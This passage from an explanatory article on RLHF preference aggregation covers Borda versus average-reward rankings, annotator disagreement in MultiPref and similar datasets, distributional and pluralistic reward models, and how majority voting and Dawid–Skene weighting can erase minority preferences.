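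Many collectors don't draw the two responses independently, so the simple Borda formula doesn't apply to their data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a more general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Training minimises the gap between actual and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. If no set of scores fits every pair, the pairs compared more often have more influence on the fitted scores.

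The ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. If the three responses in the example are equally common, response 1 ranks first. If everyone chose more randomly, as though all differences in reward were half as large, response 2 would rank first, even though nobody's order of preference had changed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people look more carefully at some pairs than at others, the fitted scores can be wrong even with unlimited data.

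Some developers collect several votes per comparison and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Response 2 would then come first, but a win with 50.2% would count as much as a unanimous one.

### The Pew surveys

To see whether such reversals are plausible outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, each with at least three answer options. The surveys were either recent or relevant to science, technology, data and AI. The researchers inferred rewards from the answers and calculated the Borda ranking that pairwise comparisons would produce. Respondents didn't compare pairs of answers, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the surveys.

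They first divided participants into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. They then assumed that the share of a group choosing an option is proportional to $e^r$, where r is the group's reward for that option. If 40% of a group choose one option and 10% choose another, the first option's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.4, and 80% of the group would choose it in a direct comparison between the two.

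For each question, the researchers started with equal pairing frequencies and searched for the smallest change that would alter the Borda ranking, while keeping every option in the data. They found such a change for 306 questions (20%), including 136 (9% of all questions) where the top option could change. For the other 1,213 questions, no choice of frequencies would have altered the ranking. One option can overtake another only if it does better against at least one alternative, and often no lower-ranked option did.

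They measured the size of a change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' frequencies, or equivalently the total share that moves from some options to others. With four options at 25% each, raising one to 48% and taking the 23 percentage points from the other three gives a distance of 0.23. For half of the 306 questions, a distance below 0.23 was enough.

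Shirali and colleagues call this a modest change, but in the example it nearly doubles one option's frequency. The search was also for the most effective change, so a random one of the same size would be less likely to alter the ranking. But equal frequencies are unusual when a language model writes the candidates, so the frequencies in a real dataset could easily be this far from equal.

In the main example, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of these, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic and 7% had neither leaning or refused to say. With equal pairing frequencies, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second of people with neither leaning, had the highest average reward. Changing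 the pairing frequencies by a distance of 0.2 was enough to remove "not too likely" from the top.

For most questions, unlike this one, the Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. Summaries don't meet the same-distribution condition because people disagree far more about short and long ones than about medium ones.

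The inferred rewards are uncertain. The method assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards and attributes their different answers to chance. The logarithm also makes average reward sensitive to rare answers, since a fall in an answer's share from 2% to 1% lowers its reward as much as a fall from 40% to 20%. The study is good evidence that pairing frequencies can matter for realistic patterns of opinion, but weaker evidence about which answer would serve people best.

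### Choosing between aggregation rules

Calling the Borda ranking a mistake presupposes that average reward is the right target. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a target is a social and policy question. Nor can a developer avoid the choice by pooling the data: as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on the sampling, the model of choice and the loss function. In the summary example, the main options give different results:

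| Rule | Summary it selects | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Short or long | Linked judgments and comparable strengths of preference |
| Borda count | Medium | Anonymous comparisons |
| Best result for the worst-off type | Medium | Known types and comparable levels of reward |
| A separate model for each person | Each person's favorite | Several linked judgments per person |

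**Average reward** accounts for how much a decision matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income applicants slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. But for the low-income minority, this information may determine whether they can afford college. Average reward would therefore keep it, even though a majority vote would remove it.

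Averaging rewards is difficult because strengths of preference have to be comparable between people. In the Bradley–Terry model, the only evidence of strength is consistency, so a careful annotator seems to care more than a hurried one with the same opinion. If type C's rewards for summaries were three times as large, medium would have the highest average, at 1.67. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

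The Borda count doesn't require anyone to compare strengths of preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favors responses that are acceptable to many people over ones that divide them. Critics object that this rewards blandness. People can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, for example by voting against a response they like because it is a strong rival to their favorite.

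The Borda winner can have a much lower average reward than the best alternative. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, which makes them comparable by definition. They multiply differences in reward by a number η, so a higher η means more consistent choices. When η is large, the best achievable average reward can be at least about η times the Borda winner's. If each person judges only one comparison, any method can fall short of the best average by a factor of about η/2.

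Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, and its guarantee holds for any pairing frequencies. But a good worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure the best result in each case. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning would train the model to write only medium summaries, because they beat both alternatives.

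A rule that protects the worst-off group gives a better argument for medium summaries. They give every type a reward of 1, whereas a short or long summary leaves two of the three types with 0. But, as mentioned earlier, choices don't reveal levels of reward. If all of type C's rewards were ten points higher, this rule would favor an even mix of short and long summaries, which gives types A and B an average of 2 each.

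The rule also needs enough data from each group. MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested it on film reviews with a simulated majority that preferred positive texts and a minority that preferred concise ones. The minority did poorly until it made up about 20% of the population, because its reward model had too few judgments to learn from. The paper's alternative learns features from all groups together and separate weights for each group, which improved win rates by up to 20%.

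Personalized models remove much of the conflict. If every type received its favorite summary, the average reward would be 3, compared with 1.33 for the best single length. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for such models and cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark.

She also warns that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles, entrench their current values or make manipulation easier. She proposes personalising only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Somebody still has to set those limits for people who disagree about them, so personal models reduce the need for an aggregation rule but don't eliminate it.

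## MultiPref: four labels per comparison from two groups of annotators

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, has four labels per comparison. This lets an analyst measure how often people disagree, which is impossible with one label per comparison. As Jha explains in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. On a five-point scale, they could mark a significant or slight preference for either response, or a tie. Some of the prompts come from HH-RLHF.

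### What a second label adds

If a dataset has one label per comparison and response 1 gets 74% of the labels, the labels alone can't show whether people disagree. Every comparison might split people 74 to 26, or people might agree on every comparison, choosing response 1 in 74% of them and response 2 in the other 26%.

A second person's label distinguishes them. If every comparison splits people 74 to 26, two randomly chosen people agree with probability

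$$0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 0.615.$$

If a share p of people prefer response 1, two people chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone prefers the same response. The disagreement rate across the dataset is the average of this probability, so it measures how divided people are on a typical comparison.

Two labels per comparison don't show whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some comparisons. Suppose the collector shuffles the order of the responses, so that the overall share for response 1 is uninformative. Two people would agree 61.5% of the time if every comparison divided people 74 to 26, but also if everyone agreed on 23% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 77%. Four labels distinguish these cases because they would split two to two on 22% of comparisons in the first case and 29% in the second. With 10,461 comparisons, this difference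 is much too large to be due to chance. In general, if p is the share of people who prefer response 1 in a given comparison, K labels per comparison determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to the K-th power.

Four labels give much less information about any single comparison. If 74% of people prefer response 1, four random annotators will be unanimous about 30% of the time and evenly split 22% of the time. In another 6% of cases, most of them will choose response 2. MultiPref can therefore show how common disagreement is, but it often can't show which response is the minority choice.

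### What labels from different people leave open

In MultiPref, each of the four labels on a comparison comes from a different person. These labels can be used to estimate the vote share, but not to tell whether a split vote reflects individual uncertainty or settled disagreement. In the example of the uniform and divided worlds, two randomly chosen people agree 61.5% of the time whether each person chooses one response with 74% probability or there are two settled camps of 74% and 26%. Telling these cases apart requires several judgments from the same person.

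Knowing each annotator's group does add something. Let c be the share of crowdworkers who prefer response 1, and e the share of experts. Two crowdworkers disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), two experts with probability 2e(1 − e), and a crowdworker and an expert with probability c(1 − e) + e(1 − c). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

$$(c-e)^2.$$

If 90% of crowdworkers and 50% of experts prefer response 1, for example, two people from the same group disagree 34% of the time on average, and two people from different groups disagree 50% of the time. The gap between these rates, 0.16, is the square of the 0.4 difference between the groups' preferences. With two annotators from each group, an analyst can estimate the average gap over the dataset without knowing what share of each group prefers response 1 in any particular comparison. With only one annotator per group,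 the analyst couldn't distinguish disagreement between the groups from disagreement within them.

### Experts against crowdworkers

MultiPref assumes that annotators within a group don't vary. Jha tested this and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. With only two experts, a disagreement leaves no majority, so getting one label per group requires a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the two groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

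To avoid this choice, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a separate label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. The 2.5% figure is these 265 as a share of all 10,461 comparisons.

The pattern was similar on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a different set of six models. On 246 comparisons, its creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Jha couldn't repeat the test on two other datasets because one had only one person rating each conversation and the other contained combined scores that didn't show who gave which rating.

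Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. But it may overstate the difference between experts and crowdworkers, because two pairs of people from the same population also disagree by chance. If every comparison split people 74 to 26 and experts were no different from crowdworkers, two unanimous pairs would pick opposite winners about 20% of the time.

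The same four labels allow a better test of whether the groups differ. If group membership made no difference, the two experts would choose the same response in a third of the comparisons with two votes for each response. A clearly higher fraction would show that the groups differ. The finding that experts disagree with each other doesn't depend on this test.

### An unchanged leaderboard

Jha then ranked the six models by average win rate, once using the experts' labels and once using the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were on MT-Bench.

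This stability reflects the gaps between the six models more than agreement between the two groups of annotators. Switching groups changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, chance alone would produce changes of roughly one point, so part of this shift is probably a real difference between the groups. Most adjacent models in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart, but one pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

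Larger leaderboards leave less room between models. Jha kept the size of the shifts fixed and spread more models evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one changes rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which is hard to check with six models. But models on real leaderboards often have closer scores than these, which would make rank changes more likely.

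Jha also tested whether language models used as judges agree more with one group. Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, each judged 2,500 of the comparisons twice, once with the responses in each order. On the comparisons where a judge's verdict was the same in both orders, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

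The lean toward the crowd is modest, and its size is uncertain. When Jha included all comparisons, as planned in advance, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were compatible with zero. Other details of the setup mattered more. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons. In a separate check, one judge gave the same verdict only 47% of the time when Jha changed only the output format. Still, a judge's reported rate of agreement with humans depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences from their training data, but hasn't tested this.

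### Why labels can cancel in a ranking but not in training

A leaderboard uses only each model's win rate, which stays the same if crowd labels turn some of the model's losses into wins and an equal number of its wins into losses. But a reward model is trained on the text of each response, so it can learn a pattern in the labels that is unrelated to which model wrote the response.

Suppose two models answer 100 prompts, and each writes the longer response half the time. Crowdworkers always prefer the longer response, and experts always prefer the shorter one. Each model wins 50 comparisons with either set of labels, so the models tie on the leaderboard even though the two groups disagree on every comparison. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to score longer responses higher, and one trained on the experts' labels would learn to score them lower.

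If the differences between groups were random, they would mostly narrow the preferred response's lead and rarely change which response is preferred. The effect on training therefore depends on whether the groups differ systematically in what they like. Jha conjectures that the choice of annotators will affect reward models but didn't train any to test this.

### Majority labels or all labels

A developer with four labels per comparison can train on all four or only on the majority's choice. If all four are used, a dissenting vote limits the favored response's lead, as in the earlier example of a three-to-one split. Training only on the majority's choice makes a split comparison look the same as a unanimous one, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

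The developer can keep the labels separate or replace them with the vote share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn label at a time has the same objective, on average, as training on the vote shares. Drawing single labels makes training updates noisier, especially for items that annotators disagree on.

Tests outside preference data support keeping annotators' disagreement in the training labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared models trained on vote shares with models trained on majority labels. They used three datasets, which cover logical relations between sentences, politeness and ambiguous images. The models trained on vote shares were at least as accurate on each dataset, and their predictions were closer to the distribution of annotators' votes, with a divergence 32% lower on average.

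Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people rated each pair of responses. They called a comparison diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

Three of the researchers read a sample of 50 diverging comparisons from each dataset and looked for likely causes. In MultiPref, they attributed 38% of cases at least partly to the length of the responses, 20% to an ambiguous prompt and 20% to formatting. Errors in a response contributed to only 14%. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in taste or interpretation. But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so they may have mistaken some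 careless answers for differences in taste.

They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, and tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset. Training on all labels made the models less confident. On MultiPref comparisons where no annotator opposed the majority, the average predicted probability for the favored response fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels. But each model was about as confident on comparisons where people disagreed as where they agreed.

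One likely reason is that a small lead can mean either that people strongly disagree or that everyone finds the responses about equally good, and a model with a single score per response can't distinguish the two cases.

### Rewards as distributions

To represent this difference, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the model predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution of rewards for each response. For two responses, these determine how one response's lead over the other in reward is distributed across annotators. A lead between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of annotators in each category is close to the actual share.

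If the average lead is zero and leads have a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of annotators should call the comparison a tie, and almost none should have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call it a tie, and 45% should have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. If annotators could only name a winner, both cases would look like an even split. The method therefore relies on the degrees of preference that most developers discard, and it assumes that "significantly better" means the same thing to every annotator.

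The table below shows the results on MultiPref. The last column gives the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging comparison as more divisive than one on which people agree, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Agreement with annotators' choices | Detection of diverging comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 |
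| Distribution of rewards | 66.4% | 0.615 |

Predicting a distribution thus improved detection without making the model worse at predicting choices. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and degrees of preference, reached 0.549 on detection but matched only 53.3% of choices.

A score of 0.615 is still too low to flag individual comparisons reliably. It might be enough to find prompts that tend to divide people, so that a developer can collect more labels for them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used such a model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the answers. For 21 of the 50 prompts they ranked as most divisive, some models complied and others refused. The grader always preferred the response that complied.

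### Sets of reward models

Even a distribution of rewards doesn't show which preferences go together. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues instead train several weighted reward models, each of which votes for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, each response's weighted share of the votes equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If three quarters of annotators prefer A, models with three quarters of the total weight should vote for A.

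A small set of reward models can come close to perfect calibration. In theory, one could draw k annotators at random and give each a reward model that reproduces their choices. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share of models that prefer A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about ten percentage points for a typical pair. This proves that such a set exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build it, since nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP.

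They therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later model on the errors that the existing set still makes. After adding a model, they adjust all the weights.

Halpern and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a collection of Reddit summaries and a dataset with simulated annotators. Sets of two to four models already had a lower error on new prompts than a theoretical model that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains leveled off at about six models. But the theoretical model is easy to beat on evenly split comparisons, where always picking a winner gives a squared error of 0.25. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 50% on these and make no error, so the result doesn't show that several models predict vote shares better than one. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate language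 model on each member and offer users different answers.

Having only four labels per comparison also makes calibration harder to measure. If 74% of people prefer A, the share among four annotators will differ from 74% by chance, with an average squared error of 0.74 × 0.26/4, or 0.048. Even a perfectly calibrated set would appear to have this error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the extra error is the same for every set, so it doesn't affect which one fits best. An analyst can estimate its size from how often annotators disagree, but only if each comparison has at least two labels.

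Reward models can be calibrated without corresponding to real groups of people. Suppose a quarter of annotators dissent on each of two comparisons. A set of four equally weighted models is calibrated whether the same model dissents both times or a different one dissents each time. We can't tell from the vote shares whether the same annotators dissented twice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same shares and aim only to find one that fits. A user who chose the "minority" model might therefore get a combination of views that no annotator holds.

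This also complicates a safeguard they propose. They show that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population while keeping the set close to calibrated. Doing so could exclude extreme views that nobody consistently holds. But it could also exclude a real minority whose members dissent on most comparisons, and the developer can't tell from vote shares alone which has happened.

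### How the handling of disagreement changes a language model

All these results concern reward models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how the handling of disagreement affects the language model itself. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, about 3.1 per response. Across the five qualities, people gave the same response different ratings in about 85% of cases.

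The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs. The table shows the average change compared with the same models before this training:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
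| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than using the majority rating, and about six times as much as using only unanimous cases. Majority voting was barely better than keeping one person's rating, so collecting about three ratings per response and then discarding the dissenting ones brought little benefit.

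The amount of data may explain part of these differences. The version with all ratings has 5,475, while the version with one rating per response has at most 1,761. If people fully agree on only about 15% of responses, the unanimous version has fewer than 300. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence that consensus itself is harmful.

The comparison between average and majority ratings is more informative, since both give about one rating per response. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Suppose two people strongly deny that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees that it is, which gives ratings of 1, 1 and 5. The majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2, so the third person still has some influence. The result for averaging therefore supports the view that dissenting ratings contain useful information, at least about toxicity.

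The scores seem reasonably reliable. According to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, two human experts who checked 50 responses agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. But lower toxicity is only an indirect measure of whether a model reflects minority judgments. Avoiding a response moves the model toward the minority if only a few people find that response toxic, but away from the minority if most people do.

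## Dawid and Skene's clinicians: when dissent is counted as error

Keeping dissenting labels makes sense if they contain information about what people want. Much of the statistics of annotation instead assumes that every item has one true answer and that any other answer is a mistake. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each clinician errs when nobody knows the patients' true condition.

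Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form for each patient. One rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated every patient once, so each patient has seven ratings and no ratings are missing. Researchers still use and extend the model, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), and it has become a standard tool for combining labels from crowdworkers.

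### Estimating the answers and the errors together

The problem looks circular. If the true conditions were known, an analyst could count each clinician's mistakes. If the error rates were known, the analyst could work out the most likely condition of each patient. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answers, for example by taking the majority's rating of each patient.
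2. Treat these guesses as true and estimate how common each condition is and how often each clinician confuses one condition with another.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability of each condition for each patient, so that ratings from more accurate clinicians have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

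In step 3, the probability that a patient's true condition is k is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of patients with condition k, $y_j$ is clinician j's rating, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that this clinician gives that rating to a patient with condition k. Statisticians call the procedure the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give an example that is small enough to follow. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for a thickening of the lining of the lungs. At least two of them reported it in 76 men. If these 76 are taken as the true cases, radiologist 2 missed 19 of them and raised a false alarm for 59 of the other 1,616 men. The algorithm then adjusts these first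 estimates:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, first estimate | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, final estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, first estimate | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, final estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance that a man is a true case if only this radiologist says so | 27% | 6% | 27% |

The last row follows from the final estimates. A majority vote would treat all three lone dissenters alike, but the method gives radiologist 2's dissent much less weight than the other two dissents.

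Walter and Irwig point out that radiologist 2 may be less accurate than the others or may apply different criteria. The results would also fit if radiologists 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. The model rules out this last possibility by assuming that, given a patient's true condition, one person's errors are independent of another's.

The method needs at least three people to work without further assumptions. With two possible answers, each person has two unknown error rates, and the share of true cases is also unknown. That makes seven unknowns for three people. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of answers provide seven independent numbers, which leaves none to test the assumptions. Four people provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so an analyst can check whether the model fits.

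Ratings alone don't show which answer is true, however many people provide them. Swapping "case" and "non-case" and adjusting the error rates to match leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore assume that people are usually right. The software by Pullin and colleagues, for instance, starts from an expected accuracy of 60%. That assumption is reasonable for anaesthetists, but when people disagree about values, it amounts to assuming that the larger camp is correct.

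The method's probabilities also differ from vote shares because they express doubt about a single fact, which more ratings would tend to remove. Pullin and colleagues, for example, estimate a 60% probability that one of the 45 patients belongs in the second category and 40% that the patient belongs in the first. If ten annotators, each 74% accurate, split seven to three between two answers that were equally likely beforehand, the majority's answer has a 98.5% probability of being correct. A developer who trained on that figure would treat a preference shared by three people in ten as almost certainly a mistake.

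### Majority votes in small panels

A plain majority vote doesn't require error rates, but it can remove a subgroup's preferences just as thoroughly. Suppose 10% of a population belongs to a subgroup whose members all prefer response B, while everyone else prefers A. If three randomly chosen people judge a comparison, there is a 72.9% chance (0.9³) that none of them belongs to the subgroup. There is a 24.3% chance that exactly one does, and the other two outvote that person. Subgroup members form a majority only 2.8% of the time.

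Larger panels make it more likely that a member is present but less likely that the subgroup wins:

| Annotators per comparison | No member present | Members present but outvoted | Members form a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0.03% |

With one label per comparison, as in HH-RLHF, 10% of the recorded winners would be the subgroup's choice. A developer who pays for three labels and keeps only the majority's choice reduces this to 2.8%. If the developer keeps all the labels, the subgroup's share remains 10% on average for any panel size.

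The same arithmetic explains why majority voting is popular. If a question has a correct answer and each person independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Whether the vote improves the data depends on whether the minority labels are slips or sincere preferences, and the calculation is the same in either case.

### How a dissenter comes to look inaccurate

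Accuracy weighting goes further than majority voting, because it carries a verdict about an annotator from one comparison to the next. Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand and an annotator is right with probability a, whichever answer is true. In the Dawid–Skene model, this person's vote then has the weight

$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Someone who is 90% accurate has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and someone who is 60% accurate has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. It therefore takes six people who are 60% accurate to outweigh one who is 90% accurate.

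A careful annotator can end up with a rating of 60%. Suppose ten annotators judge the same 80 comparisons. Fifty depend on quality, such as whether an answer is correct, and all ten annotators prefer the same response. The other 30 depend on a value, and one annotator always prefers the response that the other nine don't. Everyone is equally careful and picks the response they actually prefer 90% of the time.

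The nine determine the estimated truth on almost every comparison. The tenth person matches it on about 45 of the 50 quality comparisons but only three of the 30 value comparisons, or about 48 of 80 (60%). Because the model has no separate error rates for quality and value questions, it reduces this person's weight on all 80 comparisons, including the 50 where they are as reliable as anyone else.

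These weights can also overturn the few votes that a subgroup wins. If two people with this record choose B and one person rated 90% accurate chooses A, the odds for A are 9 to 1.5², or four to one. The estimated truth is A, although B got two of the three votes.

If values decided 60 of the 80 comparisons instead of 30, the tenth person's estimated accuracy would fall to 30% and their weight to −0.85. With a negative weight, their choice of B would count as evidence for A. This is sensible for someone who misread the scale and reversed every answer, but here the developer would be training the model to do the opposite of what a careful annotator wants.

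### Removing annotators

Some developers exclude annotators instead of giving them less weight. To select annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' answers with those of its researchers and used 75% agreement as a flexible cutoff on one test (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). The dissenter in the example would miss that cutoff. Anthropic did not filter the annotators of HH-RLHF by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor.

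Many collectors also judge a dataset's quality by how much its annotators agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, objects that high agreement scores require collectors to remove the people or labels that diverge. This is not always true, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement by reducing mistakes. But a collector under pressure to report a high score has a reason to drop dissenters.

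Automatic spam filters create a similar risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods that score annotators' reliability and remove those with the lowest scores, and found that filtering distorts the distribution of labels. One of these methods, MACE, assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label or is spamming, so it has no category for someone who read the item carefully and disagrees.

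These methods do not distinguish errors from what Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call human label variation. An error has an invalid cause, such as a misclick or a misunderstood instruction, and better training or a better interface can reduce it. Human label variation comes from real ambiguity or differences between people, so it remains even when everyone is careful. Citing the study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues attribute less than a quarter of the disagreements in those datasets to pure error. They acknowledge that telling error from variation is still difficult in practice.

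### Answers without a preference behind them

Even when a disagreement isn't an error, it may not reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled view about what they are judging and answer because the task requires it. The paper draws on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

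Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems salient, so different wording may produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or careless reading. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, is a good basis for training or representing different groups.

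The researchers separate these by checking whether each annotator's judgments are consistent. An annotator should give similar answers to the same item on different days, to the same content in different words, to the same responses in a different order, and to different items that involve the same value. Each check needs at least two judgments from one person and an identifier that links them. Most preference datasets lack suitable repeated items, so the researchers use two that happen to contain them.

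PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, includes cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 repeated judgments that differed by at least 15 points and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts depend on the researchers' own view of whether the content could support a real preference, and they cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

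In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average ratings and reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Demographic traits, ideology and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so collectors couldn't have avoided it by recruiting different kinds of people.

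The flips show that filtering changes verdicts, but not that it improves them, since dropping any set of annotators would flip some prompts on which opinion is nearly even. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from how consistency is measured. If a person rates everything between 90 and 100, no two of their ratings can differ by 15 points, while the ratings of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. A consistency filter could then remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

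Even so, checking people against themselves is much fairer to dissenters than checking them against each other. In the example with 80 comparisons, all ten annotators would repeat their own answer 82% of the time, including the one whom the Dawid–Skene model rates as 60% accurate. A developer who asked some questions twice would find that this person is as reliable as the others and really does disagree with them.

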